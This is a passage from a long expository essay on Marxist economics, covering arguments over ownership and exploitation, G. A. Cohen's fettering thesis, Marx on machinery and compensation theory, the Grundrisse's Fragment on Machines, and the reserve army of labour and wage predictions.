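Readers often take the argument to be that the workers should own the yarn together because they made it together. Critics reasonably reply that the spinners agreed to sell their time for a wage, which they received whether or not the yarn sold. The owner bought the cotton and machines and bore the loss if prices fell. The people who grew the cotton and mined the coal also contributed to the yarn, but nobody thinks they own part of it, because the owner has paid them.

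Engels's example of the medieval craftsman gives his argument only limited support. The craftsman owned the yarn and the loom, so the example cannot show whether the cloth was his for that reason or because he wove it. Engels conceded that the journeymen who helped him did not own it. The argument from joint work to joint ownership needs a further premise, that people have a right to what they make. This is close to the view of the English philosopher John Locke, and Cleaver presents Marx as turning it against the capitalists, who defended property as the fruit of a person's own labour and then claimed the fruits of other people's. The charge of hypocrisy is fair against anyone who argues that way, but not against an owner who relies on contract alone. Even with Locke's premise, the mill would go to its 800 workers, as in a co-operative, whereas Engels wanted it to go to society as a whole.

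Marxists who do think capitalism unjust object to the wage contract itself. As *Analytical Marxism* sets out their case, workers are formally free but must sell their labour power to some capitalist or other. G. A. Cohen refined this argument by granting that any one worker might escape by opening a shop, but he held that workers are unfree as a class because there are not enough openings for all of them. John Gray, who thinks capitalist institutions best promote freedom, separates at least three arguments in Cohen's case in *Against Cohen On Proletarian Unfreedom* (2009) and finds flaws at several crucial points. Another argument charges capitalism with exploitation without relying on the labour theory of value. John Roemer's 1985 version, as given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, compares the hours a person works with the hours it took to make what the wage can buy. If eight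 hours' pay buys a coat that took four hours to make, the exchange of labour is unequal. Whether it is also unfair remains open, since someone had to provide the workshop.

Engels had a different answer, which avoids the dispute over contracts. He wrote that people could abolish classes only when economic conditions allowed it, not merely by coming to see that classes were unjust. He thought those conditions had arrived because private ownership had come to hinder production. A wage contract can be fair and still belong to a system that leaves factories idle every ten years. Marx and Engels's prediction does not depend on the system being unjust, though they did sound indignant about injustice (chapter 32 calls the capitalists "usurpers").

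If the prediction is about production, as this reply holds, the account of craftsmen and factories explains how the conflict arose but doesn't show how it will end. Marxists then have to show that private ownership holds production back.

### Two ways of holding production back

G. A. Cohen did the most to work out what this could mean. In *Karl Marx's Theory of History* (1978) he read the 1859 preface as a theory in which property systems survive because they help productive power to grow, and give way when they stop doing so. He compared this to birds having hollow bones because hollow bones help them fly. The political theorist Jon Elster objected that nothing comparable to natural selection explains why a society should get the property system its technology needs. The obvious answer is that people may try out new arrangements and the more productive ones spread. The Stanford Encyclopedia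 of Philosophy argues that this creates a dilemma, because the outcome would then depend on what people happen to try, and Marx could no longer predict communism. It also describes the historical record as patchy, with long periods in which unproductive systems stagnated and nobody overthrew them. Other Marxists prefer to rely on class struggle. *What is living and what is dead in the marxist theory of history* concludes that two attempts to rescue Cohen's theory become plausible only by turning into class-struggle theories.

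Cohen's more lasting contribution was to distinguish between holding back the growth of productive power and holding back its use. Growth here means how fast a society improves its machines and skills, and use means what it does with those it already has.

Capitalism still appeared to be growing strongly in Engels's day. He and Marx had written in the *Manifesto* that the bourgeoisie could not exist without constantly revolutionising the instruments of production. In a note to the pamphlet, Engels printed estimates that put the total wealth of Great Britain and Ireland at £2.2 billion in 1814, £6.1 billion in 1865 and £8.5 billion in 1875. By these estimates, wealth grew by about 2 per cent a year over the first 51 years and 3.4 per cent over the last ten. Wealth in money is an imperfect guide to productive power, but these figures show no sign of a slowdown. Marx's condition in the preface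 gives his theory some protection, since a defender can always say that capitalism has not yet developed everything it has room for. But Engels gave up that defence when he wrote "This point is now reached" about the stage at which class rule becomes a hindrance.

Cohen therefore rejected the test of complete stagnation. He proposed a relative test instead, as Joshua Cohen (a different philosopher) recounts in *Minimalist Historical Materialism*. Under this test, a property system holds production back if output over time is lower than it would be under some other system. This is more plausible but much harder to apply, because it requires a comparison with an economy that may not exist.

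The case about use is stronger, and it is the one the crises support, since idle mills and unemployed spinners are visible waste. Marx had listed the restriction of useful production by exchange value among capital's inherent limits, in a notebook passage that *Der Gefesselte Marx* quotes. A mill runs only if its cloth will sell at a profit, even when people need cloth.

A system that wastes capacity in this way may still expand it quickly, so the waste alone does not show which system does better. Suppose a privately owned economy uses 80 per cent of its capacity on average and adds 3 per cent to it each year, while a socialist economy starts with the same capacity, uses all of it and adds 2 per cent. The socialist economy starts out producing 25 per cent more, but the private one overtakes it in the twenty-third year. Which did better depends on how much weight one gives to the people living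 in the first two decades.

G. A. Cohen suggested counting the standard of living instead of output alone. Joshua Cohen replies that this leaves the theory too vague to explain much. It gives no way to judge whether more work for more pay is an improvement, or whether a higher average makes up for greater inequality. Without answers, Marxists cannot say when private ownership has become a fetter and so cannot predict when people will replace it.

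Productive power may also be misused even when every factory is busy. Bertram (2024), in *G.A. Cohen on the output bias*, examines this part of Cohen's book. If output per hour doubles, a firm working a 60-hour week can make the same goods in 30 hours or twice as many in 60. Cohen argued that competition pushes firms towards making more goods, because a firm that chose shorter hours would lose sales to its rivals. On this view, capitalism prevents people from having the life with much less toil that it makes possible.

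Laws and trade unions can resist the pressure, since a limit on hours that binds every firm puts none at a disadvantage, and Bertram points to countries that made remarkable reductions in working hours during the twentieth century. He also doubts that private ownership causes the bias towards output. Firms owned by their workers would still have to compete, as Cohen recognised. If competition causes the bias, mill workers who owned their mill jointly could still end up working long hours to keep up with the mill next door. The Soviet Union had abolished private ownership and still favoured output over leisure, which Bertram attributes to rivalry between states. Late in life Cohen accepted that a complex economy needs market signals, but as far as Bertram knows he never went back to what this meant for his argument.

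## Marx on what happens to workers replaced by machines

Marx began chapter 15 of *Capital Volume One* with a remark by the economist John Stuart Mill, who doubted that all the mechanical inventions made by then had lightened anyone's daily work. Marx replied that owners bought machines to make goods more cheaply and to keep more of the value their workers added, not to lighten the work.

### When an owner buys a machine

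An owner compares the price of a machine with the wages it will save. Marx pointed out that a machine can therefore be too expensive for the owner even if it takes less labour to build than it saves. For example, suppose 150 men earn £3,000 a year between them and, on his theory, work half of each day for themselves and half for the owner, so that they add £6,000 of value. A machine that did their work for a year and cost £4,000 would save a third of the labour, but the owner would not buy it, because the men cost him only £3,000.

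Low wages therefore keep machines out. The English did not use an American stone-breaking machine because English stone-breakers earned so little, and women still sometimes hauled canal boats in place of horses. But when the Factory Acts restricted children to half a day, some woollen manufacturers needed two sets of children. The parents would not accept lower pay for half-timers, so the manufacturers bought machines instead. This argument does not depend on the labour theory of value, since the owner only compares the price of the machine with the price of the labour it replaces.

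### Longer days, faster work and strikes

Once an owner has paid for a machine, he has good reasons to keep it running. A machine that lasts 15 years at 8 hours a day might last 7½ years at 16 hours, making the same quantity of goods but recovering the owner's money in half the time. He wants the money back quickly because a better or cheaper machine may appear and reduce the value of his own, a risk Marx called moral depreciation. A longer day also raises daily output without new buildings. The cotton manufacturer Ashworth told Nassau Senior that a labourer who puts down his spade makes eighteen pence of capital useless, while one who leaves the mill makes £100,000 useless.

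Machine work required less strength, so owners could hire women and children. One employer advertised for young people "not younger than what can pass for 13 years", because children under 13 could legally work only six hours a day.

Marx had a further explanation for the long day, which does depend on the labour theory of value. If 24 men each give the owner one unpaid hour in a twelve-hour day, he gets 24 unpaid hours. Two men with a machine work a total of only 24 hours, so they could give him as much only if he paid them nothing. Marx thought owners lengthened the day, without knowing why, to make up for the unpaid labour they lost by dismissing workers.

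When Parliament limited hours, owners tried to get more out of each one. In April 1844 Robert Gardner cut the day in his two Preston factories from twelve hours to eleven. In the weaving department, where he left the machines as they were, average weekly earnings rose from 10s. 1½d. to 10s. 3½d. Marx concluded that the weavers were producing more in eleven hours than they had in twelve, simply by working more steadily. Other owners ran their machines faster. Mule spindles turned 5,000 times a minute in 1839 and 6,000 in 1862, by which time the law had cut the day to ten hours.

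Work was already speeding up before these laws. Lord Ashley told the House of Commons that a worker following a pair of mules walked 8 miles a day in 1815 and 20 miles in 1832. Gardner's weavers also gained a free hour without losing pay. The factory inspectors praised the shorter day but reported that the faster pace was harming workers' health. Marx expected the strain to force another cut in hours, and noted that Lancashire workers had begun campaigning for an eight-hour day in 1867.

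Owners could also use machines against strikes. James Nasmyth, who invented the steam hammer, testified that after the engineers' strikes of 1851 he had brought in self-acting tools and cut his workforce from 1,500 men to 750. Andrew Ure, an admirer of factories, described the self-acting mule as a creation "destined to restore order among the industrious classes". Marx thought one could write a history of the inventions made since 1830 solely as weapons against workers' revolts.

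The word "solely" goes too far. Nasmyth said his profits rose considerably, so the tools would have been worth buying without a strike. The self-acting mule also did not get rid of the men it was meant to replace. But Nasmyth and Ure were on the employers' side and had no reason to invent this motive.

### The machine and its use by capital

Machines reduce the time and effort needed to make a thing, yet the people who worked with them had longer days and were more exhausted. Marx blamed this on capital's use of machines, not on the machines themselves. He accused economists of treating anyone who criticised that use as an enemy of machinery. He compared them to Bill Sikes, the murderer in *Oliver Twist*, telling a jury that the knife was to blame for the cut throat and asking whether it would abolish knives when surgeons need them.

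Harry Cleaver's study guide *Machinery and Modern Industry* offers a modern example. In a commercial laundry, a washing machine lets the owner dismiss workers. At home it shortens a chore and nobody loses a wage, so housewives wanted the machines that factory workers had sometimes smashed. (Even at home the saving was smaller than it might have been, since advertisers persuaded people to wash their clothes more often.)

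Marx wrote that workers needed time and experience to learn to distinguish machinery from the way capital used it, and he gave the Luddites as an example of people who had not learned this. He was unfair to the Nottinghamshire knitters, who had targeted the frames used for shoddy work.

The distinction also requires Marx to show that different owners would use the same machines differently. There is some reason to think they would. If a machine halved the work in a mill owned by its workers, they probably wouldn't dismiss half their number. They might halve their hours instead, if competition from other mills allowed it.

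### The carpet factory

Marx took compensation theory to mean that a machine that displaces workers necessarily frees enough capital to employ those same workers. He tested it with the example of a carpet factory that employs 100 men at £30 a year each. The owner dismisses 50 of them and buys a machine. Marx left out the costs of buildings and coal to keep the sums simple.

| | Before | With a £1,500 machine | With a £1,000 machine |
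|---|---|---|---|
| Raw material | £3,000 | £3,000 | £3,000 |
| Machine | none | £1,500 | £1,000 |
| Wages | £3,000 | £1,500 | £1,500 |
| Men employed | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Capital set free | – | none | £500 |

Buying the more expensive machine uses all the money that had paid 50 men, so none is left to hire anyone. The cheaper machine leaves £500, enough to pay about 16 men, but they would also need materials to work on. If half the £500 went on materials, as in the old factory, the rest would employ only eight.

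Building the machine creates some jobs, but fewer than the machine eliminates, because the £1,500 that used to go entirely to wages now also has to cover the machine-maker's materials and profit. In *Theories of Surplus Value*, a manuscript of 1861–63, Marx worked through a similar case from Ricardo, in which a £5,000 machine replaces 100 men at £50 each. If the machine-maker earns 10 per cent, his own outlay is about £4,545, enough for just under 91 men if he spent it all on wages. He also has to buy iron and replace his own tools, so he employs far fewer. The manufacturer doesn't buy a new machine every year, so to keep the mechanics busy until the first one wears out, another manufacturer has to buy one and dismiss more men.

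The carpet example leaves out what the owner gains. If the £1,500 machine wore out in a year, the carpets would cost £6,000 to make, as before, and he would have no reason to buy it. If it lasts ten years, the yearly cost is £3,000 for materials, £1,500 for wages and £150 for wear, a total of £4,650. The £1,350 saved each year goes to the owner as profit or to his customers as cheaper carpets, and they can spend or invest it. If all of it went to wages, it would employ 45 men. McCulloch's argument rested mainly on savings of this kind, so the carpet example does not refute it.

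In the manuscript, Marx largely accepted the argument. Ricardo had described ten men who turn a flour mill until wind or water takes over. Flour becomes cheaper, and Marx wrote that the money buyers save has the same effect "as if new capital had been accumulated". The miller also keeps the wages he used to pay the men. But Marx denied that either sum was "destined" for the ten men. The miller may build another mill or lend the money to someone else. Food that the men would have eaten may be exported or feed servants, or workers in another trade may get a rise.

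Marx was right that the savings need not reach the people who lost their jobs. In *Capital* he added that a man trained for one narrow operation is worth little outside his trade, and that new young workers compete for any vacancies each year. These are good reasons to expect displaced workers to suffer even while employment grows elsewhere, as many hand-loom weavers did, but they do not show that the country as a whole ends up with fewer jobs.

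### When dismissed workers stop buying

Marx did argue that machinery could reduce employment even in trades that had not installed it. The 50 carpet-makers used to spend their £1,500 on food, clothes and other necessities. After their dismissal they buy much less, and the prices of those goods fall. If this lasts, the suppliers dismiss some of their own workers, who then have less to spend too.

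Whether total employment falls depends on what happens to the £1,500. In the first year it goes to the machine-maker, who spends it on materials and wages. In later years, on the ten-year assumption, £1,350 of it goes to the carpet manufacturer or his customers. If they spend it, total spending need not fall, though a baker near the carpet factory may lose trade while a coach-builder gains some. Marx allowed for this when he wrote that prices fall only if no extra demand comes from elsewhere. But a few lines later he claimed to have proved that machinery causes dismissals in other trades, when he had shown only that it can.

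Marx's argument is stronger if the people who gain from the machine do not spend the money. He noted in *Marx's Economic Manuscripts of 1861-63* that owners can keep part of their gains as money instead of buying equipment or hiring workers. McCulloch, following the law of markets, had assumed that keeping the money would not matter.

Marx also makes a point in favour of compensation in the same manuscript. When machines cheapen the goods that workers live on, employers in every trade can pay lower money wages without making anyone worse off. Employing the same workforce then takes less capital, and owners can use what they save to expand. Marx thought this happened more slowly than machines put people out of work.

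### Where new jobs came from

Marx agreed that machinery can increase employment in other industries, but he denied that this had anything to do with compensation theory. If machines make only as much cloth as people used to make by hand, total labour must fall, even counting the people who build the machines and dig the coal, because otherwise the cloth would not be cheaper. But output usually grows. Suppose power looms weave 400,000 yards with fewer weavers than it once took to weave 100,000. The looms use four times as much yarn, so spinning mills and cotton growers have to supply four times as much.

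The spread of machinery created work in coal and metal mines and in machine-making. Machine-making employed 60,807 people in England and Wales in 1861. Machinery also helped to expand slavery. The number of slaves in the United States rose from 697,000 in 1790 to nearly four million in 1861, and Marx connected the increase with the growth of cotton spinning.

Cheap materials also created work at the next stage of production. Machine-spun yarn kept hand-loom weavers fully employed at good wages until the power loom arrived. Cheap cloth meant more work for tailors and seamstresses until the sewing machine arrived. As owners grew richer, they bought more luxuries, many of them imported, which employed more people in shipping. Society could also spare labour for canals, docks, tunnels and bridges, which take years to pay off.

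Marx used the 1861 census of England and Wales to compare total employment in five of the entirely new industries with that in older occupations.

| Occupation | People in 1861 |
|---|---|
| Domestic servants | 1,208,648 |
| Farm labourers | 1,098,261 |
| Textile factories | 642,607 |
| Coal and metal mines | 565,835 |
| Metal works and manufactures | 396,998 |
| Railways | 70,599 |
| Gas | 15,211 |
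| Steam navigation | 3,570 |
| Telegraphy | 2,399 |
| Photography | 2,366 |

The new industries in the last five rows employed 94,145 people, a little over 1 per cent of the eight million whom Marx counted as economically active. There were almost thirteen servants for every worker in these industries, and slightly more servants than workers in all the textile factories and mines together. Marx called the servants "modern domestic slaves" and thought machinery had made it possible to have so many, because fewer people could now produce the necessities and the rich could afford to employ the rest in their homes.

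The comparison is striking but proves less than Marx wanted. Domestic service was an old occupation, and one census cannot show how much of it was due to machines. Marx did report that the number of male servants nearly doubled between 1861 and 1870, but nearly nine in ten servants in 1861 were women. New industries also look unimportant in a single census because they start small, so modern studies of new kinds of work follow occupations over decades. Finally, servants were employed. Marx could fairly object that service was a poor exchange for a skilled trade, but that objection concerns the quality of the new work.

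### More workers, but fewer for each pound

Employment can recover even in the trade that mechanises. Marx imagined a business that has £500 of capital a week, spends three-fifths of it on wages and pays each worker £1. Mechanisation cuts the wage share to one-fifth.

| Weekly capital | Machines and materials | Wages | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| £500, old methods | £200 | £300 | 300 |
| £500, mechanised | £400 | £100 | 100 |
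| £1,500, mechanised | £1,200 | £300 | 300 |
| £2,000, mechanised | £1,600 | £400 | 400 |

In general,

workers employed = capital × share spent on wages ÷ wage per worker.

The wage share has fallen to a third of what it was, so capital must triple before the business employs 300 people again. At 5 per cent growth a year, that takes between 22 and 23 years, too long to help a forty-year-old man who has just lost his job. When capital reaches £2,000, the business employs 100 more people than it did at the start.

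Marx still counted a relative loss of 800 jobs, because £2,000 would have employed 1,200 people under the old methods. But the business might never have had £2,000 under them. Marx himself wrote that the unusually high profits of early mechanisation speed up the growth of capital and attract more from outside.

The recovery may not last either. If new machines cut the share spent on wages from a fifth to a tenth, the £2,000 would employ only 200 workers. In British silk factories, the number of spindles grew by 27 per cent between 1856 and 1862 while the number of workers fell by 7 per cent. Marx expected such periods to alternate with others in which owners built more factories using the machines they already had, and hired again. By this arithmetic, employment could rise or fall over the long run, depending on whether capital grows faster than the share spent on wages shrinks.

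### The notebook passage of 1857–58

About ten years before *Capital*, Marx imagined that machinery might end the need for most work. He wrote about this in a passage of some twenty pages, known as *The Fragment on Machines*, in the notebooks now called the *Grundrisse*. The notebooks were first published in Moscow in 1939–41.

Marx started from the transfer of skill from worker to machine, which he would describe again in *Capital*. He supposed this would continue until production hardly needed direct labour and the worker stood beside the process, supervising it as a "watchman and regulator". How much a society could produce would then depend mainly on its scientific knowledge and very little on how many hours people worked. Marx called this shared knowledge the "general intellect", using the English words. Matteo Pasquinelli's *On the origins of Marx's general intellect* (2019) traces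 the phrase to British campaigns for popular education in the 1820s.

Marx argued that capital keeps reducing the labour needed to make things while still treating labour time as the only measure and source of wealth. He concluded that once direct labour was no longer the main source of wealth, "production based on exchange value breaks down". Workers would take over the surplus they produced, and people would measure wealth by their free time. He quoted an 1821 pamphlet's claim that a nation is truly wealthy when its people work 6 hours a day instead of 12.

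In the same passage, Marx wrote less cheerfully that the most advanced machinery makes people work longer than they did with the crudest tools. Angry Bear's *Marx's "most realistic… most amazing insight!"* (2022) disputes the view that he had forgotten class struggle and poverty when he wrote it, citing nearby pages on paupers and overpopulation.

Some later writers have treated the passage as Marx's central account of how capitalism will collapse. Heinrich (2013), in *The 'Fragment on Machines'*, argues that it contains mistakes Marx later corrected in *Capital*. Marx assumed that machines could replace labour without limit, whereas owners buy them only when they cost less than the wages they save. He was also unclear about what he meant by wealth. If he meant useful things, labour had never been their only source, since land and tools contribute too. If he meant value, by his own theory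 labour still creates it, including the labour that went into the machines. And even if labour time did become a poor measure of value, the economy would not necessarily break down.

*Capital* also answers the French economist François Quesnay, who had asked why owners who care only about the exchange value of their goods keep trying to lower it. Heinrich gives Marx's later answer that owners care about surplus value, not total value. When machines cheapen what workers buy, workers cover their wages in a smaller part of the day, and the owner keeps what they produce in the rest. Saving labour is therefore one way capital grows.

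Heinrich's corrections and the breakdown argument both rely on the labour theory of value, so rejecting the theory would not save the argument. One could still worry, more simply, that people without wages cannot buy what the machines make. Marx came close to this point in the notebook when he wrote that capital which saves too much labour ends up producing more than it can sell.

The date helps explain why Marx expected a breakdown. Heinrich notes that a world economic crisis began in 1857, and that Marx hurried to write because he feared the revolution would come before his book was ready. The crisis soon passed and capitalism emerged stronger. By 1867 Marx no longer argued that machinery would make labour time irrelevant. He expected factories to keep needing workers, and to keep hiring and dismissing them.

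## The reserve army of labour and what Marx predicted

In chapter 25 of *Capital Volume One*, Marx turned from the single factory to the whole country and asked what happens to workers as capital accumulates, that is, as owners keep reinvesting part of their profits.

Marx began with a case in which capital grows without further mechanisation, so each £100 employs as many people as before. The demand for labour then grows as fast as capital. Sooner or later it exceeds the supply of workers, and wages rise. Marx accepted that workers could then buy more clothes and furniture and save a little, though he compared this to loosening a "golden chain". But if higher wages cut too far into profits, owners invest less, the demand for labour weakens and wages fall back. He concluded that accumulation determines wages, not the other way round.

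### From £6,000 to £18,000

Marx then added machinery back into his analysis. Suppose a capital of £6,000, half of it spent on wages, grows to £18,000 while the share spent on wages falls to 20 per cent. To convert total wages into a number of jobs, suppose also that each worker earns £30 a year at the start.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total capital | £6,000 | £18,000 |
| Machines, buildings and materials | £3,000 | £14,400 |
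| Wages | £3,000 | £3,600 |
| Workers, if pay stays at £30 | 100 | 120 |
| Workers, if pay rises to £36 | – | 100 |
| Workers, if pay rises to £40 | – | 90 |

Capital has tripled, but spending on wages has risen by only a fifth. Under the old methods, a capital of £7,200 would have paid the same £3,600 in wages.

Applying the formula from Marx's £500 example to two dates gives

change in employment = change in capital × change in the wage share of capital ÷ change in pay,

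where each change is a multiple of the starting figure. Here capital is multiplied by 3 and the share by 0.4, so with pay unchanged employment is multiplied by 1.2. To keep the original 100 people in work, capital has to grow 2.5 times, to £15,000. If pay also rises by a fifth, it has to triple. For small yearly changes one can simply subtract. If capital grows by 5 per cent, the wage share of capital shrinks by 3 per cent and pay rises by 1 per cent, employment grows by about 1 per cent. (The wage share of capital is different from the labour share, which compares wages with income.)

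Marx wrote that a 20 per cent rise in the demand for labour now "requires a tripling of the original capital". This is true only while owners are changing their methods. Once wages have settled at 20 per cent of capital, a 20 per cent increase in capital creates 20 per cent more jobs. His argument therefore depends on the composition of capital, the ratio of spending on machines and materials to spending on wages, continuing to rise. He expected it to go from 1:1 to 2:1 and eventually to 7:1 and beyond.

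Marx said that in cotton spinning, the ratio of spending on machines and materials to spending on wages had risen from 1:1 in the early eighteenth century to 7:1 by the time he was writing. Over the same period, the quantity of machines and materials used by a given amount of spinning labour had grown many hundred times. The ratio rose much less because machines and materials had become cheaper. Marx recognised this but did not consider that they might become cheap enough to stop the ratio from rising.

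Marx also expected large firms to speed up mechanisation. Firms grow only gradually when owners reinvest their profits, and families divide fortunes between heirs. But centralisation, the takeover of small firms by large ones, can enlarge a firm suddenly, and credit and joint-stock companies speed it up by combining capital that already exists. In ten English counties, the number of farms under 100 acres fell from 31,583 in 1851 to 26,597 in 1861. Centralisation in an industry would reach its limit when one firm owned the whole industry. Marx thought merged firms would dismiss workers in greater numbers when they replaced their old equipment.

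### How the reserve regulates wages

Marx also called the reserve army of labour the relative surplus population, because its workers were surplus to capital's needs at the time rather than too many for the country to feed. Like Engels, he thought owners relied on this reserve in a boom, when other industries could not spare workers.

In December 1847, Marx had explained in his notes *Wages (draft for lectures)* how a few unemployed people affect everyone's pay. If 50 of 1,000 equally skilled workers have no job, he argued, the 50 set the wage for all. They cannot store their labour and wait for a better price, so they accept less, and employers need not pay the other 950 more. This exaggerates the effect, since employers cannot replace 950 people with 50, but they can credibly threaten to replace any one worker.

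In *Capital* Marx applied this to the trade cycle, which he thought lasted about ten years. In slumps and ordinary times, a large reserve holds wages down. In a boom the reserve shrinks and wages rise, but enough of it remains to restrain workers' demands. Unlike Engels, Marx made no exception for the brief peaks of prosperity. The reserve also makes people with jobs accept longer hours, which lets owners manage with fewer workers and so enlarges the reserve. Marx claimed that England would have too few workers to maintain its output if everyone worked a reasonable day.

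Gottheil (1962), in *Increasing Misery of the Proletariat*, points out that Marx never specified how much unemployment it takes to make wages fall. Marx also did not explain why booms end. Some later Marxists filled this gap with models in which scarce labour raises wages, cuts profits and causes the slump, and they cited the opening of chapter 25 in support. Cámara Izquierdo (2022), in *The General Law of Capitalist Accumulation and a Labor-Shortage Theory of Cycles*, objects that the opening assumes no technical change, so it cannot be Marx's account of a mechanising economy. He thinks such models may be right but that Marx did not propose one.

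### Why not blame population?

Marx argued against Malthus that births respond to wages too slowly to refill the reserve. Malthus's own estimate supports this, since he allowed 16 or 18 years for extra births to become extra workers. By then a ten-year cycle would have ended and another begun.

Marx used English farm wages as an example. Between 1849 and 1859, war, railways, factories and mines drew labourers off the land, and weekly pay in Wiltshire rose from 7 to 8 shillings. Farmers bought machinery rather than wait for their labourers to have more children and, as Marx added in his 1865 lecture *Value, Price and Profit*, enlarged their farms and turned ploughland into pasture. Labour soon became plentiful again. The number of farm labourers fell from 1,241,396 in 1851 to 1,163,217 in 1861. The figures do not show how many of these 78,000 lost their jobs to machines and how many left for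 better ones, but either way the adjustment took far less than a generation.

Marx used Ireland to test the claim that overpopulation causes poverty. Famine and emigration reduced its population from 8.2 million in 1841 to about 5.5 million in 1866, so if the claim were true, the survivors should have prospered. Government inspectors reported in 1870 that money wages had risen by 50 to 60 per cent in twenty years, but Marx cited the accounts of an Irish workhouse to show that the price of necessities had doubled. On those figures, a week's pay bought 20 to 25 per cent less. He argued that the surplus of labour was as large as ever, because landowners had merged small farms and turned ploughland over to cattle, which need fewer workers.

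One workhouse is weak evidence of prices across a whole country. Wages are also hard to compare, since many labourers before the famine received a cabin and a potato plot as part of their pay. The Irish case does show that labour need not become scarce when population falls, if the demand for labour falls too. Population may still have mattered, since even more people would presumably have competed for the same jobs if emigration had stopped.

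### Three forms of the reserve

Marx distinguished three forms of the reserve, apart from the extra unemployment of a slump.

- The floating form consists of workers whom modern industry repeatedly dismisses and takes back. Many factories employed boys until they grew up and then discharged most of them. Some found other work and some emigrated, while the factories hired younger boys.
- The latent form is less visible because its members still have some work. Marx's example was the farm labourer ready to move to a town as soon as a job appeared there. English villages had too many labourers for most of the year and too few at harvest.
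- The stagnant form consists of people with very irregular work, long hours and the lowest pay. Many worked at home for a manufacturer, like the outworkers scattered across the Irish countryside who sewed for the shirt factories.

Below these groups Marx placed the paupers, who lived on public relief. Some could work, some were orphans whom employers took on in good years, and others were too old, ill or injured to work.

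The reserve is therefore larger than the number of unemployed people. Someone sewing shirts for fourteen hours a day is not unemployed in the modern sense, but would take a better job. Cámara Izquierdo adds that the floating part shrinks and grows with each business cycle, whereas the latent part changes over decades. Employers in a town can therefore run short of workers in a boom while the country still has a large reserve.

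### Does the reserve have to grow?

Marx's "absolute general law of capitalist accumulation" states that as wealth and capital grow, the reserve army of labour grows relative to the employed workforce, and the number of paupers also rises. The reserve's relative growth does not follow from a fall in the share of capital spent on wages.

The Austrian Marxist Otto Bauer devised a scheme in which spending on machines and materials grows by 10 per cent a year, while spending on wages and the population both grow by 5 per cent. If owners start with £400 in machines and materials and £100 in wages, they can employ 100 workers at £1 each. Another five people are looking for work. After ten years wages have fallen from 20 to about 14 per cent of capital, but there are jobs for 163 people. Whether the reserve army has grown depends on how many people want work.

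| Yearly growth of the workforce | Workforce after ten years | Jobs | Without work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 155 | 163 | none |
| 5% | 171 | 163 | 8 (5%) |
| 6% | 188 | 163 | 25 (13%) |

The reserve starts at about 5 per cent of the workforce. It disappears in the sixth year in the first case, stays the same proportion in the second and nearly triples in the third, even though owners mechanise at the same rate in all three. In the first case, wages would start to rise well before the end of the ten years.

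The reserve grows in relative terms only if the number of people who need wage work grows faster than employment. Marx therefore needed two further claims. The first is that accumulation is too slow to offset the falling share of capital spent on wages and any rise in pay. He expected that share to fall ever faster, but he also thought that machinery and centralisation speed up accumulation, and he gave no reason why one effect should always outweigh the other. He even wrote that the number of workers in the centres of modern industry was increasing on the whole, though more slowly than production.

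The second is that enough new workers keep arriving. Marx pointed to women and children entering factories, labourers leaving the land, and craftsmen and small owners who had lost their businesses. These sources can last for decades but eventually run out, because a village can send its surplus labourers to town only once. Rosa Luxemburg, a Polish-born Marxist, criticised Bauer for relying on population growth to supply workers. In *The Accumulation of Capital* she also faulted Marx for counting only people whom capitalist production had already drawn in or displaced. She argued that capitalism needs a steady supply of workers from peasant societies and non-capitalist countries. If she was right, the reserve in one country may depend on how easily its employers can hire abroad.

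Marx's own account of wages also counts against unlimited growth of the reserve. When the reserve shrinks, wages rise, and owners respond by investing less or buying machines. This refills the reserve, which is a good argument that capitalism always keeps a reserve and rebuilds it after each boom. But a larger reserve lowers wages, which leaves owners more profit to invest. Low wages also give them less reason to mechanise, as Marx noted of the English stone-breakers. Both effects create jobs, provided owners can sell what the extra workers make. For the reserve to keep growing, competition would have to force owners to mechanise quickly even when labour is cheap.

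The pauper statistics in the chapter do not settle the matter. The official count in England rose by 14 per cent, from 851,369 in the mid-1850s to 971,433 in 1865, while the population was growing by about 12 per cent a decade. The count reached 1,079,382 in 1863 because the American Civil War had cut off cotton supplies. By these figures, the number of very poor people was large and varied with trade, but it hardly grew relative to population. Marx objected that the count increasingly understated poverty because workers had come to hate the workhouse. That may be true, but the count still cannot be used as evidence for growth that it failed to record.

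### Did Marx predict falling wages?

Marx's statements about wages changed over twenty years. In his notes of 1847, which he never published, he plainly predicted both relative and absolute impoverishment. He expected "a double fall in wages", in which workers would receive less in proportion to society's wealth and also fewer goods.

In April 1849 Marx published some of the lectures as newspaper articles, which later became the pamphlet *Wage Labour and Capital*. In them he showed that one kind of impoverishment can occur without the other. Suppose a day's wage falls from 3 shillings to 2 while the price of everything the worker buys falls by two-thirds. The 2 shillings now buy twice as much as the 3 did, yet the employer's gain has grown faster than the worker's. Marx compared such a worker to the owner of a small house whose neighbour builds a palace. But elsewhere in the series he wrote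 that as machinery spreads and competition among workers increases, "the more do their wages shrink together", so readers can quote the 1849 text on either side of the dispute over which kind of impoverishment he predicted.

Marx was less ambiguous in his 1865 lecture, where he said that the general tendency of capitalist production was "not to raise, but to sink the average standard of wages", towards a minimum. He defined the lowest possible minimum as what workers need to survive and raise children, so he was predicting a fall in real living standards. But he also said that custom affects wages, that American wages were high because workers could leave to farm their own land, and that trade unions could slow the fall, though he did not think they could reverse it while the wage system lasted.

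Two years later, in *Capital*, he wrote that the growth of capital must worsen the worker's lot, "be his payment high or low". Because he included well-paid workers, his prediction cannot be about pay alone. The harms he listed in the preceding lines were work that had lost its interest, submission to the employer's rule, and a working day that took over the worker's life. Hunt (1995), in *Property & Prophets*, takes the passage to mean that workers' conditions worsen relative to the affluence of capitalists. That is part of the meaning, but a longer day or a more tedious job leaves a worker worse off whatever the employer earns.

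Marx did not concede that workers were becoming better off. When William Gladstone, then in charge of the government's finances, said in 1863 that the poor were growing "less poor", Marx replied that they remained just as poor relative to the rich. He added that the London Orphan Asylum was paying 20 per cent more for provisions than ten years earlier. He did predict absolute misery for growing numbers of people in the reserve and among the paupers, but his general law does not require the real wages of people with jobs to fall.

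The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises, a leading critic of socialism, argued that Marxists had replaced the absolute theory with a relative one, and that orthodox Marxists had by then conceded that physical misery was declining in the most advanced countries. Mises had a point about Marx's followers, but Marx himself had published the relative argument in 1849, before he had any such evidence to explain away. Gottheil argues that the prediction of increasing misery does not follow from Marx's theory of wages and employment, so rising living standards refute the prediction but not the theory. This argument is persuasive for real wages, because in Marx's theory wages can rise whenever labour is scarce.

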